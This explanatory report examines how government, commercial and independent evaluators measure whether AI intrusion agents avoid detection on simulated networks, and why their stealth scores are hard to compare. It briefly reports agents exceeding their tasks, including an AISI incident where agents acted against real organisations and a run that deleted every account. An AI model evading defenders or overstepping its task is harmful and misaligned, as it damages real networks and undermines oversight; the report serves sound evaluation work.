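# Harmonizing stealth tests of AI intrusion agents across government and third-party evaluators

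## What is a stealth test, and who runs one?

A stealth test measures whether a computer network's defences notice an attack by an AI model. The attacker is an AI intrusion agent, a model that uses tools to carry out a multi-step attack. The network is a mock-up controlled by the evaluator, the person or organisation running the test. The evaluator records whether the defences noticed the agent while it pursued its objective, when they noticed it, and which sensor or defender did so. Evaluators include government institutes, contracted security companies, model developers and independent researchers.

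Stealth tests are new. Evaluators long measured hacking skill mainly with capture-the-flag challenges, in which the agent breaks into a vulnerable server and returns a hidden string of text. A program can grade the answer by matching the string, but this doesn't measure how much detectable activity the agent caused. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk about the work of Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), Ghanem (2025) complained that challenges with good defensive monitoring were very hard to find, and said that whether an agent can avoid getting caught is probably the first thing he would want to check. AISI turned to cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for attack and defence exercises. A range can include several operating systems, firewalls between its parts and working security tools, so an evaluator can see whether the agent sets off those tools.

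### One run from start to finish

An evaluator might build a range that imitates a small company and tell the agent to read a certain file on the finance server. Ghanem said that AISI's ranges at the time started the agent inside the network, on the assumption that an attacker had already got in. The model acts on the network only through a scaffold, software that gives it tools and memory, sends its commands to the range and returns their output. This loop continues until the agent reaches the objective, gives up or runs out of time or computing budget.

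Much of what the agent does leaves traces in logs and network records, which are called telemetry. For example, a server logs each sign-in, and a network sensor records that two machines have exchanged data. There is too much telemetry for a person to read, so software checks it against a rule set, a versioned collection of patterns and thresholds that determine which events raise an alert. One rule might raise an alert when a single account fails to sign in ten times within five minutes. The sensors, rules, alerting software and the people or AI systems that watch the range together form the detection stack.

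Detection stacks differ a good deal in what they catch. In AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, the institute's engineers ran AI agents against a staging copy of their own research platform. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event. A more advanced system, which scanned the cloud environment and had sensors on the machines, flagged some of it. An evaluator with only the basic system would have recorded the agent as undetected.

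On real networks, staff also open files, mistype passwords and install updates, which fills the telemetry with events that have nothing to do with an attack. If a stack processes a million harmless events a day and wrongly flags one in ten thousand, its operators face a hundred false alarms daily, and the agent's alert has to stand out among them. On a range without simulated staff, every suspicious event comes from the agent, so an oversensitive rule set will look excellent even though a company that installed it would soon switch it off. A detection figure therefore means little without the false alarm rate. Background activity now also includes the legitimate AI tools that organisations run on their networks, and Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in a report on detecting offensive AI agents, expect such agents to blend in with those tools.

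Defences differ in what they do after an alert. A passive detector records events and raises alerts but never interferes, so its alerts don't affect the agent's run, and the evaluator can save the telemetry and score it again later with a different rule set. An active defender, which may be a human security team or another AI system, can respond by blocking an address, locking an account or cutting a machine off from the rest of the network. An agent that might have reached the finance server in its fourth hour may never get there because the defender shut it out in the second, so the score has to distinguish being caught from failing for some other reason.

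*Synthetic APTs* (2026), a study that pitted AI attackers against an AI defender on two ranges, is an example of the active kind. The defender started thirty minutes before the attacker. It typically ran on the server that collected the range's logs, with access to network monitoring and to sensors on the machines, and it took steps to contain any intruder it detected. The researchers measured stealth as the time between the attacker's first observable action and the defender's first detection event, and recorded what triggered the detection. They counted an alert, a log entry or a response by the defender as a detection event. Other evaluators could reasonably count only alerts, which would lengthen some of the times.

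The last component is the scorer, a program, person or AI model that decides whether the agent reached its objective and whether the defences detected it. The second decision needs a definition of a qualifying alert, fixed before the run. A cautious definition would require that the agent's own actions caused the alert, that it was serious enough for a defender to look at, and that it came before some stated cut-off. With that settled, the scorer can compute the undetected success rate:

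undetected success rate = (valid runs in which the agent reaches its objective and no qualifying alert occurs) ÷ (all valid runs)

In a hypothetical series of twenty runs, two crash because of faults in the range, leaving eighteen valid ones. The agent reads the file in twelve of them, and in five of those twelve no qualifying alert occurs. The undetected success rate is 5/18, or about 28%. Dividing by successes instead gives 5/12, or about 42%, which is how often the agent goes unnoticed when it succeeds. An advantage of the undetected success rate is that an idle agent scores zero, because it reaches no objectives even though it raises no alerts.

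Dawson and Wood (2026), in *StealthBench*, use a formula of the same shape, which they call the safe success rate. They exclude runs spoiled by the test software or the network, and count runs in which the agent hit its step limit as failures. Three AI models, rather than a detection stack, judge stealth. They read the full transcript of the agent's actions and vote on whether it behaved discreetly, under six headings that range from the handling of passwords it finds to needless activity. Only one heading concerns setting off monitoring systems. The rate therefore reflects a judgement of the agent's conduct, and a run could fail with the judges without triggering an alert under a real rule set, or pass and trigger one.

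### Stealth against whom?

AI safety researchers also use "stealth" to mean a model's ability to evade oversight by the people who built or operate it, for instance by sabotaging work in ways that reviewers miss. They worry that the model may have aims its developer does not know about. A stealth test as described above requires no such aims. The evaluator has ordered the attack, knows the agent's goal and can usually read every command it issued, so the agent is trying to hide only from the defenders of the simulated network.

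The distinction can blur in practice, because an evaluator has to monitor the test as well as the range. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 evaluation in which the institute ran a cyber challenge 122 times with several models and open internet access. In ten runs, an agent went beyond its task and acted against real people and organisations. AISI's own security monitoring picked up unusual data leaving a test system, and staff stopped the runs within about an hour. An alarm like this is part of the evaluator's safety arrangements and would not count as a detection in a stealth test, which counts only alerts from the security stack guarding the range. AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after the incident. It resumed most evaluation activity around the start of October, with tighter internet controls and real-time monitoring of the runs, according to *Building a more secure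 environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

### Who runs the tests, and on what access

Government institutes tend to see models earlier and with fewer restrictions than the public does. In the incident report, AISI describes itself as a trusted testing partner that can switch off developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block help with hacking. It does so to find the most a model can do, so the results do not describe the public product. Time is usually the constraint, and Ghanem spoke of short windows before a model's release in which to gather as much information as possible. The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has relied on voluntary agreements with developers for early access. The two institutes also work together, as in NIST's *UK AISI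 / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The European Union's AI Office has a different legal basis. It is part of the European Commission, which Article 92 of the EU's AI Act empowers to request access to a general-purpose model in order to evaluate it.

Contracted companies get their access from the developer whose model they examine. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes an evaluation that the security firm worked on with OpenAI. The evaluation used three sets of tasks, one of which had a category named "Evasion". Such a firm can get deep access and often has specialist staff, but it depends on the developer's cooperation, so readers will want to know who chose the tests and who approved the text.

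Developers have the most access. They can test unfinished versions, vary the safeguards and run the model as often as their budget allows. They can also act on a result before outsiders hear of it. When preliminary tests of its upcoming Astra model could not rule out the company's highest level of cyber risk, OpenAI tightened its internal security, including by isolating test environments and restricting network access. Developers publish much of their testing in the long documents that accompany a release. Anthropic's document for Claude Mythos Preview, for example, has a chapter on cyber tests.

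Independent researchers usually test commercially available models. Dawson and Wood reached seven of their eight models through a commercial service that resells access and the eighth through OpenAI's own interface. Models accessed this way normally have their public safeguards in place, so a poor score may mean the model refused to attempt an attack that it would have attempted for an institute testing without those safeguards. Models with downloadable weights are the exception, since anyone with enough hardware can run them privately. Independent researchers can compensate for their limited access by publishing more of their work. Dawson and Wood released their tasks, software, transcripts and verdicts, which a government institute with a sensitive range may be unwilling to do.

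### Why anyone needs to compare the results

Most of the well-known results on AI and hacking come from undefended networks. In the spring of 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* notes that the range had no active defenders and that the agent was not penalized for actions that would trigger alerts. AISI therefore could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system.

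Harder ranges have narrowed the gap but not closed it. Zero Energy, the network in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), had stronger security controls and no planted way in, and both models solved it in every completed run. But the network had no security team watching and responding, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out, so the result doesn't show whether the models could have avoided detection.

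Release decisions depend on this. Developers have policies that promise extra safeguards above a certain level of danger, and some of the thresholds refer to detection or to the quality of the defence. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists these thresholds. Anthropic's mentions "hard-to-detect network intrusions", and one of Meta's concerns the automated compromise of a corporate-scale environment with best-practice protection. The Forum acknowledges that there is limited consensus on what "best practice" security is. A developer's model could cross the threshold on one evaluator's network and stay below it on another's.

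GPT-6 Astra shows how hard it is to compare results when several evaluators test one model. Irregular concluded that the capabilities it observed did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. In AISI's tests, the same model broke into the most secure range in every completed run. By Thesis9's account, AISI regards its Astra results as support for OpenAI's top risk rating, one criterion of which is a new end-to-end attack on a hardened target. The two findings may be compatible, since Irregular's targets included current commercial software and devices, AISI's was a purpose-built company network, and "hardened" may not mean the same in both. But readers can't tell from the published conclusions alone, and claims about stealth would be harder still to compare because the rule set, the background activity and the defender could also differ. Epoch AI, a research group outside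 the laboratories, has already worked on a similar problem, gathering all the public evidence it could find on Mythos Preview to judge whether its cyber abilities were the leap that Anthropic had described.

### Three aims of comparison

People who ask for "comparable" results may want any of three things, each of which places different requirements on the test. *S*(*a*, *d*) is the undetected success rate of agent *a* against test environment *d*, which consists of the range, its detection stack and the scoring rules.

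Repeating a result means measuring *S*(*a*, *d*) again and getting the same value, within the scatter expected from a limited number of runs. This requires pinning, in which evaluators fix and record the exact version of every component, including the model, scaffold and rule set, so that they or someone else can rerun the same test. A public release such as Dawson and Wood's directly supports this, though a developer can still withdraw the model.

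Comparing two models means estimating *S*(*a*₁, *d*) − *S*(*a*₂, *d*). Both models must run in the same environment, and attributing the difference to the models also requires the same scaffold and budget. A single evaluator can do this privately and can keep the detection stack secret, as long as it doesn't change between the two sets of runs. AISI's Zero Energy exercise had this form, with OpenAI's models on one range, but it scored success rather than stealth.

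Comparing two evaluators means keeping the agent the same and measuring how much the result changes between their environments, *S*(*a*, *d*₁) − *S*(*a*, *d*₂). Both evaluators would have to run the same reference agent, used only to measure how strict each stack is. If it goes undetected in 60% of runs at one institute and 20% at another, the second institute's test is harder for that agent.

Readers usually can't get either difference from separate publications. If one evaluator reports *S*(*a*₁, *d*₁) and another reports *S*(*a*₂, *d*₂), the gap between the two scores mixes the stealth of the agents with the strictness of the defences. A model that scores 40% against lax defences may be easier to catch than one that scores 15% against strict defences.

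## What do the published stealth results measure?

Subtracting one evaluator's score from another's makes sense only if both scores measure the same thing, and the public results that bear on stealth measure several different things. They include other AI models' ratings of how carefully an agent behaved, the agent's pass rate on a set of tasks labelled "Evasion", the time an AI defender took to notice it, and how often it broke into a network where nobody was responding to the alerts.

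### Conduct, as judged by other models

The most detailed public figures come from StealthBench, which Dawson and Wood released in July 2026. Its fourteen tasks are based on eleven real incidents in which AI agents working in bug bounty programs found a genuine flaw but did something a professional tester would regret. One agent, for example, leaked a secret access key into the target's own logs. Each task is a small web application with a weakness and a hidden string that proves the agent has exploited it, and each can be solved carefully or carelessly.

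Dawson and Wood planned to have each of the eight models make five passes at each of the 14 tasks, for a total of 560 runs. Faults at the companies hosting the models spoiled some runs, so they ran extra passes. They also kept the earlier valid runs, which brought the final count to 771.

Each of the three AI judges passed or failed every run and gave it a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means faultless conduct. Two votes out of three decided the verdict. Dawson and Wood report three measures:

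safe success rate = (runs that solve the task and pass the judges) ÷ (all valid runs)

reckless solve rate = (runs that solve the task and fail the judges) ÷ (all valid runs)

Stealth@Solve = (sum of the judges' average scores over the solved runs) ÷ (number of solved runs)

The first two add up to the share of runs in which the model solved the task. Claude Opus 4.8, the leader, had 117 valid runs. It solved the task and satisfied the judges in 63 of them (53.8%), solved it recklessly in 32 (27.4%) and failed to solve it in the other 22.

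| Model | Valid runs | Solved | Safe success | Reckless | Stealth@Solve | Safe success, tasks weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 117 | 95 | 53.8% | 27.4% | 0.656 | 45.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 99 | 91 | 52.5% | 39.4% | 0.578 | 43.7% |
| GLM 5.2 | 119 | 103 | 50.4% | 36.1% | 0.558 | 42.9% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 112 | 73 | 41.1% | 24.1% | 0.611 | 34.9% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 70 | 33 | 40.0% | 7.1% | 0.822 | 40.0% |
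| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70 | 41 | 35.7% | 22.9% | 0.601 | 35.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69 | 44 | 34.8% | 29.0% | 0.540 | 34.3% |
| Trinity Large Thinking | 115 | 47 | 34.8% | 6.1% | 0.843 | 29.5% |

In the headline result, no model exceeded 54% safe success. Dawson and Wood take this to mean that even the best model fails to operate stealthily in nearly half its runs. That is too strong, because 54 of Opus 4.8's runs fell short of safe success, and in 22 of those it never solved the task, which by itself does not show how noisy it was. The reckless solve rate is a better measure of how often a capable agent gave itself away. For Opus 4.8, that rate was about a quarter.

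The models' ranking also depends on the measure. Trinity Large Thinking ties for last on safe success but ranks first on Stealth@Solve, because it solved few tasks and usually satisfied the judges when it did. Stealth@Solve is close to the share of solved runs that passed. For Opus 4.8, that share is 63/95, or 66%, and Stealth@Solve is 0.656. The two are within three percentage points of each other for every model, so the judges' finer scores add little to their yes-or-no verdicts.

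The rates in the table's last column depend partly on how each model's valid runs were spread over the tasks. Dawson and Wood argue that the unequal run counts don't bias the comparison, since each model's rate uses its own total, but that would require every model's runs to be spread evenly, and Opus 4.8's weren't. It had ten valid runs on each of the seven tasks where it scored between 60% and 100%, but only five to nine on each of the other seven, where it scored zero. Its easier tasks therefore count for more in its total. Weighting all fourteen tasks equally lowers its rate from 54% to 45.0% and shrinks its lead over Nemotron 3 Ultra, whose runs were evenly spread, from about fourteen points to five. Part of the 54% ceiling therefore comes from which runs were valid.

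StealthBench's instructions told the agents to investigate the target and write down the hidden string. They didn't mention staying unnoticed, and the agents did not know their discretion was being graded. StealthBench therefore measures how stealthy agents are without being asked. A stealth test in the sense used so far would normally tell the agent that detection matters, or at least penalize detection. A model that did badly on StealthBench might do much better if it knew this, or it might do no better, and the published rates don't show which.

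Two runs on one task show what the judges were looking for. The application had a faulty permission check, which an agent could prove by changing the list of users. Trinity Large Thinking created one throwaway account and scored 1.00. GPT-5.6 Sol altered the existing accounts, then deleted all five, including the administrator's, and scored 0.00. The runs differ mostly in the damage they did, and most people would agree with the judges about which agent behaved better. But a rule set that raises an alert on every new account would have caught Trinity Large Thinking, and one that ignores account changes would have caught neither agent.

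Dawson and Wood checked the judges against each other. All three agreed on 87.9% of the 770 runs with complete verdicts. Since judges who guessed would agree some of the time, researchers usually correct for chance with a statistic called kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The three-judge version came to 0.834, which is high by the usual conventions. But the judges all had the same written instructions on what counted as a failure in each task, so the figure mainly shows that they could apply those instructions consistently. All three judges (GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3) were also among the eight models under test. They didn't know which model's transcript they were reading, but models with similar training may share blind spots. Dawson and Wood acknowledge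 that agreement is not accuracy, and leave a comparison with human experts to future work. They also leave open whether commercial security software would notice what the judges noticed, which is the more important check for comparison with other stealth tests.

Results also depend on how researchers access a model. When Dawson and Wood first ran GPT-5.6 Sol through a reseller, a content filter stopped it from taking any action in 50 of 70 runs. Counting those runs as failures would have capped its score at 20/70, or 29%. They instead used OpenAI's own interface with a key from its programme for approved security users. Even then, they had to switch off the model's step-by-step reasoning to make its tools work, so its score of 34.8% may understate what it can do. Claude Opus 5 refused all the tasks and does not appear in the ranking.

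### Evasion tasks with unpublished scoring

The Evasion results in Irregular's assessment of GPT-6 Astra are the closest thing to a stealth score for a current leading model. GPT-6 Astra scored 52%, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 51%. Irregular has not published what the tasks involve, how many there are, what the agent must evade, or what counts as success.

Evasion is one of three categories in a suite of 22 short tasks. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of the 22 at least once and averaged 100% in the other two categories, so the two tasks it never solved must both be Evasion tasks. If each task counts equally, its 52% average on Evasion means the category must have at least five tasks, because with four tasks and two zeros the average could not exceed 50%. With exactly five, the model would have averaged 87% on the three it could solve. The 52% may therefore combine tasks that the model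 nearly always passes with others that it never does, rather than reflect an even chance of evading a given defence.

The Evasion score changed little between the two models, while the other scores rose. On Irregular's hardest suite, which uses real software and devices, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and its predecessor solved 34. On a suite of longer attack scenarios, the average success rate rose from 27% to 59%. If the Evasion tasks are a good measure, skill at avoiding detection did not improve along with general hacking skill. The published figures are also consistent with a real improvement that the average doesn't show, because the unsolved tasks may be too hard for either model and the others so easy that there is little left to gain.

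Both models presumably attempted the same tasks, so their results can be compared with each other but not with anyone else's. An evaluator trying to repeat the test would not know whether an agent passes by reaching an objective without triggering an alert, or by getting a single file past a scanner with no wider attack.

### Time until an AI defender notices

*Synthetic APTs*, which set AI attackers against an AI defender, measures stealth as the time until the defender's first detection event. This has an advantage over a yes-or-no score because a defender who notices an intruder within five minutes can do much more about it than one who notices after five hours.

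A time can't be turned into an undetected success rate on its own, though. Suppose the defender notices an agent after twenty minutes. If the agent had already read the file it was after at minute fifteen, and the evaluator stops counting alerts once the agent reaches its objective, the run is an undetected success. If the agent needed an hour, the run is a detection. To convert one measure into the other, a reader needs both times for every run:

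undetected success in a run: *t*ₒ < *t*_d

where *t*ₒ is the time at which the agent reaches its objective and *t*_d is the time of the first qualifying alert. A run in which the agent never reaches its objective can't satisfy this, whatever the defender does.

Runs without a detection cause a further problem because they have no detection time to average. If a defender notices the agent after ten, twenty and thirty minutes in three runs and misses it in two others, the average detection time is twenty minutes. That makes the agent sound easy to catch, even though it went undetected in 40% of its runs. Evaluators who report detection times should therefore also report how many runs ended without a detection and how long those runs lasted.

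*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) likewise pits attackers against an AI defender, but it reports the outcome of the contest, which depends on several abilities. An attacker may win because the defender never saw it, or because the defender saw it and reacted too slowly, and only the first has to do with stealth. The defender's model also affects the result, so upgrading the defender may worsen the record of an unchanged attacker. Both studies come from researchers with a commercial interest in the subject. This makes independent replication more valuable, particularly where the same people choose both the attacker and the defender, but it is no reason to dismiss the results.

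### Success on ranges where alerts cost nothing

The best-known figures come from AISI's ranges and measure whether the agent broke in. AISI reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones, the 32-step corporate attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI estimated that the full attack would take a human about twenty hours. A later version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, and finished an industrial range called Cooling Tower in 3 of 10.

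An agent on The Last Ones lost nothing by making noise, but its score does put a loose limit on stealth. Every undetected success is also a success, so for any given set of runs:

0 ≤ undetected success rate ≤ success rate

If AISI had added a passive detector to the range, Mythos Preview's undetected success rate in those first ten runs could have been anywhere from 0% to 30%. These bounds apply only to those runs. An agent that knew alerts would count against it might attack differently, and might therefore succeed less often.

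Results on Zero Energy, AISI's harder range, constrain the undetected success rate even less. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 that finished; a fault in the test infrastructure cut the twelfth short. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A 100% success rate is consistent with any undetected success rate from 0% to 100%.

The exercise's stated aim was also to test whether models could get in, by finding and exploiting an attack path on their own (AISI, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) explains that the agents had to recover the stored, scrambled form of an administrator's password in the research part of the network. An agent that did this had solved the range, however many alerts it might have caused.

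According to Zorz's account of the technical report, the Zero Energy range ran automated endpoint protection, which is software that watches individual machines for malicious activity and can block it. No person or AI system responded to its alerts. The agents' success shows that the protection did not stop them, but it may still have detected them, since an alert has no effect on an attack if nobody responds.

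The range was easier than a real network in another way that bears on stealth, because AISI had switched off a group of Windows protections that worked badly with the simulation. But the lack of real users would have made the agents easier to spot. A real company's network would be noisier and probably better watched, and it is hard to say whether the noise or the monitoring would matter more.

A misconfigured router also let the agents reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI had meant them to start outside the protected part of the network and work their way in. They still had no login details, but according to Thesis9, AISI treats the runs as having effectively begun with the attacker inside. This would be a serious flaw in a stealth test, because the agents could skip a stage of the attack in which a sensor might have caught them. In the next version,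 AISI plans to test starting points outside and inside the network separately. Stealth scores would benefit from the same separation, because getting in and moving around leave different traces.

Two models that both succeed every time could differ greatly in how often they succeed undetected if one takes much longer than the other. GPT-6.2 Astra's median solve took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*. If a defender had a constant 5% chance of noticing the agent each hour, the probability of escaping notice would be 0.95^15.4, or about 45%, for the shorter run and 0.95^42.6, or about 11%, for the longer one. Real detection is less even, because an agent may do something conspicuous in one hour and nothing visible in the next.

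AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra and ran all three models with their cyber safeguards off. This is another difference from StealthBench, whose agents ran with their default safeguards apart from the special access for GPT-5.6 Sol. In its April report, AISI said it would move on to ranges with active monitoring, endpoint detection and real-time incident response. Zero Energy has some of these defences. A range with all of them could produce a true undetected success rate if AISI decided beforehand which alerts count.

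### Numbers from developers that look similar

Developers publish safety figures that a reader could easily mistake for stealth results. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of cyber jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This test measures how often the model declines to help an attacker, whereas a stealth test measures how often it succeeds undetected once it has agreed to help. A model could refuse nearly everyone and still be very hard to detect when someone does get past its safeguards, so a high refusal rate isn't a substitute for a low undetected success rate.

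Monitoring by the developer can cause the same confusion. OpenAI describes monitoring GPT-6 Astra's complete activity during internal use, including its chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before it acts. Such a monitor may well detect an attack, but it uses information that no network defender has. If it caught 95% of attacks, we would still know little about whether the company under attack would notice them, because the company sees only its own telemetry. The StealthBench judges also have information that a defender would lack, because the transcripts they read include notes in which the agent explains what it is about to do.

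One of Anthropic's risk thresholds mentions network intrusions that are hard to detect. Evaluators need to measure detection from the defender's side to tell whether a model has crossed it, because neither refusal rates nor monitoring of the model's reasoning would show this.

### Which results share a measured quantity?

The table compares the results. The second column lists what could have detected the agent, and the third gives what a run must achieve to count.

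| Result | What could notice the agent | What the score counts | Figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dawson and Wood, StealthBench | Three AI judges reading the transcript afterwards | Valid runs that solve the task and pass the judges | 34.8% to 53.8% across eight models |
| Irregular, Evasion tasks | Not public | Not public | GPT-6 Astra 52%, GPT-5.6 Sol 51% |
| *Synthetic APTs* | An AI defender that responds | Time from first observable action to first detection event | A length of time |
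| *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* | An AI defender | How the contest turns out | An outcome |
| AISI, The Last Ones | No defenders or defensive tooling | Runs that finish all 32 steps | Mythos Preview 3 of 10, later version 6 of 10 |
| AISI, Zero Energy | Automated endpoint protection, with nobody responding | Runs that recover the administrator's password data | GPT-6.2 Astra 12 of 12, GPT-6 Astra 11 of 11, GPT-5.6 Sol none |

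Most comparisons within a row are sound. The eight models in StealthBench faced the same judges, Irregular's two models faced the same suite, and AISI's three OpenAI models faced the same range. But no two evaluators can be shown to have measured the same stealth quantity, so comparisons across rows are harder to support. StealthBench and AISI both publish the share of runs in which an agent reached its objective, but this measures hacking success, and their targets differ too much for a useful comparison. An agent that recovers a string from a small web application has done far less than one that takes over a company's research network.

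StealthBench's safe success rate is the closest match in form to the undetected success rate. An evaluator could convert the first into the second by replacing the judges' verdict with a qualifying alert from a detection stack. The published percentages aren't enough to do this, but rerunning the public tasks with sensors installed would be, and would also show how often the judges and the sensors agree. *Synthetic APTs* could join the comparison if it reported, for each run, when the attacker reached its objective and when it was detected. Irregular's tasks would first need a definition of success.

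Three evaluators have tested GPT-5.6 Sol, and their measures differ widely. It scored 34.8% on StealthBench with its reasoning switched off, 51% on Irregular's Evasion tasks, and zero on Zero Energy with its safeguards disabled. These scores don't show whether Irregular's defences are laxer than StealthBench's, or whether the model is stealthier against one than the other. The StealthBench score reflects the opinion of three judges, one of which was GPT-5.6 Sol itself. The Irregular score has no public definition. The Zero Energy score would have been zero even if no sensor had noticed the model, because it never reached the objective.

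## How can the same runs yield different stealth scores?

GPT-5.6 Sol's three scores come from three separate sets of runs, so the model may have behaved differently each time. But two evaluators could publish different scores even from identical recordings of the same attacks, because each would choose which rules to run on the telemetry and which of the resulting alerts to count.

### One set of runs, two rule sets

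In an invented example, an evaluator runs an agent 20 times on a range with a passive detector. All 20 runs are valid, and the agent reaches its objective in 12 of them. The evaluator saves the telemetry and scores it with two rule sets. Rule set A raises a qualifying alert in 6 of the 12 successful runs. Rule set B, which has all of A's rules plus some extra ones, flags the same 6 runs and 4 more.

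| | Rule set A | Rule set B |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs with no qualifying alert | 6 | 2 |
| As a share of all 20 runs | 30% | 10% |
| As a share of the 12 successes | 50% | 17% |

The agent's score ranges from 10% to 50%, even though its behavior is the same throughout. A reader who saw 50% from one evaluator and 10% from another would probably conclude that they had tested very different models. Dawson and Wood use both denominators, dividing by all valid runs for safe success and by solved runs for Stealth@Solve.

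### The same attack under different detectors

Real detectors can differ more than A and B do. In AISI's test of its own cloud platform, the autonomous agent started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach data researchers should not be able to read. The test ran on a staging copy with the same detection systems as the live platform. The basic commercial alerting system flagged nothing, although automated probing uncovered a five-step route to other users' data. The more advanced system detected the agent's repeated attempts to take on other credentials and some unexpected network traffic leaving the staging copy.

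AISI has not published how many runs the agent made or how many each system flagged, so readers can't calculate an undetected success rate for either system from the case study. AISI says only that the advanced system identified some aggressive behaviour as anomalous. Whether that would count as a qualifying alert depends on the scoring rule.

Recorded attacks allow closer comparisons. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) uses eight sets of alerts, each alert labeled true if the attack caused it and false if ordinary activity did. Two of the sets come from the same simulated attack on a small company. Wazuh, which here worked from records on individual machines, raised 7,661 true alerts, while Suricata, which inspects network traffic, raised 44. On a yes-or-no score, the attack would count as detected in both cases, but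 about one in three of Wazuh's alerts was true, compared with one in 209 of Suricata's.

In another simulation, an eight-day attack on a corporate network, Suricata raised about 130,000 alerts, only two of which came from the attack. Sigma rules, a public collection of patterns for searching logs, raised 1,819 alerts on the Windows logs, of which 51 were true. The two Suricata alerts technically count as a detection, but few security teams would have found them among the 130,000.

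Sometimes one product misses an attack that another detects. *Analyzing Root Causes of Intrusion Detection False-Negatives* (2019) describes an attack that triggered a matching alert under Suricata's default rules but not under those of Snort, a similar product. In another case, Snort raised alerts that were too vague to suggest the actual attack, so the researchers counted it as a miss. An evaluator who accepted any alert would have counted it as a detection.

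The settings of a single product matter too. *Multi-Stage Attack Detection via Kill Chain State Machines* (2021) compares a minimal and a full configuration of the network monitor Zeek on the same attack data. The minimal configuration detected a malware download, movement between machines and the removal of data. The full configuration also raised a few alerts about the initial break-in, along with many false alerts. An evaluator measuring time to detection could therefore record a much earlier time with the full configuration, if someone picked out the real alerts.

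A detector that is strict on one network may not be strict on another. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues, 2026) tested several detectors on recordings from an exercise by DARPA, the American defence research agency, and scored each from 0 to 1 on how well it surfaced at least one sign of each attack. Orthrus scored 0.80 on one recording and 0.01 on another, while Velox scored 0.87 and 0.51. An evaluator who found the two equally strict on the first network would have been badly wrong about the second.

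Guerra and colleagues also varied the threshold at which their detector, Theseus, raises an alert. On one recording, lowering the threshold to 60% of its original value, with no other change, raised the detector's F1 score from 0.25 to 0.62. F1 combines the share of attack processes that a detector finds with the share of its flags that are correct.

Rule sets A and B could even be two versions of the same public collection. Long and Evans (2026), in *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories*, traced 6,859 rules from the Sigma project and the software company Splunk and found that maintainers had changed the detection logic of about 56% of them at least once. For roughly a quarter to a third of the rules, the changes alternated between catching more and raising fewer false alarms. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) reports that exclusions, which tell a rule to ignore certain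 events, accumulate in such collections and persist. A newer version may therefore miss a run that an older one would have flagged.

### False alarms that look like detections

So far every alert in the example has come from the agent. Suppose that rule set A also raises false alarms at random, at an average rate of 0.05 an hour, or one every twenty hours. For a ten-hour run:

chance of at least one false alarm = 1 − e^(−0.05 × 10) ≈ 39%

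If any alert counts as detection, false alarms will make an agent that leaves no trace look detected in 39% of ten-hour runs. If every run in the example lasts that long, rule set A's six undetected successes fall to 3.6 on average, and the score falls from 30% to 18%. The effect is greatest for slow agents, because a forty-hour run has an 86% chance of at least one false alarm.

A rate of 0.05 false alerts an hour is also optimistic. The lowest rate in Uetz and colleagues' eight data sets works out to about 2.7 an hour, and Wazuh's rate in the small-company simulation to about 160. At either rate, a ten-hour run would almost certainly contain a false alert, so a rule that counted any alert would give every agent a score of about zero.

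Production networks can be noisier still. *Ruling the Unruly* (Teuwen, Zambon and co-authors, 2025) studied two organisations whose networks produced about 30 million alerts and 42 security incidents in 390 days, or roughly 700,000 alerts per incident. The count includes alerts from rules that the monitoring company had silenced, so its analysts would have seen fewer. The company recorded an incident only if at least one step of an attack had succeeded, so alerts about failed attacks count as noise in these figures, whereas a stealth test might well count them as detections.

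An evaluator can deal with false alarms better than a company can because it has a record of everything the agent did. It can compare each alert's time, machine and account with that record and discard alerts the agent did not cause, though this takes care. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) matched alert rules to attack steps by hand, using a week of data that included simulated users. The paper acknowledges that most of the alerts seen were matched to an attack step regardless of where they came from. The matching was meant to inform an AI defender, but a stealth test that scored alerts this way could count an employee's mistyped password against the agent.

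When tracing is impossible, an evaluator can run the range without the agent, measure how often false alarms occur, and correct the average:

corrected rate = observed rate ÷ (1 − chance of a false alarm)

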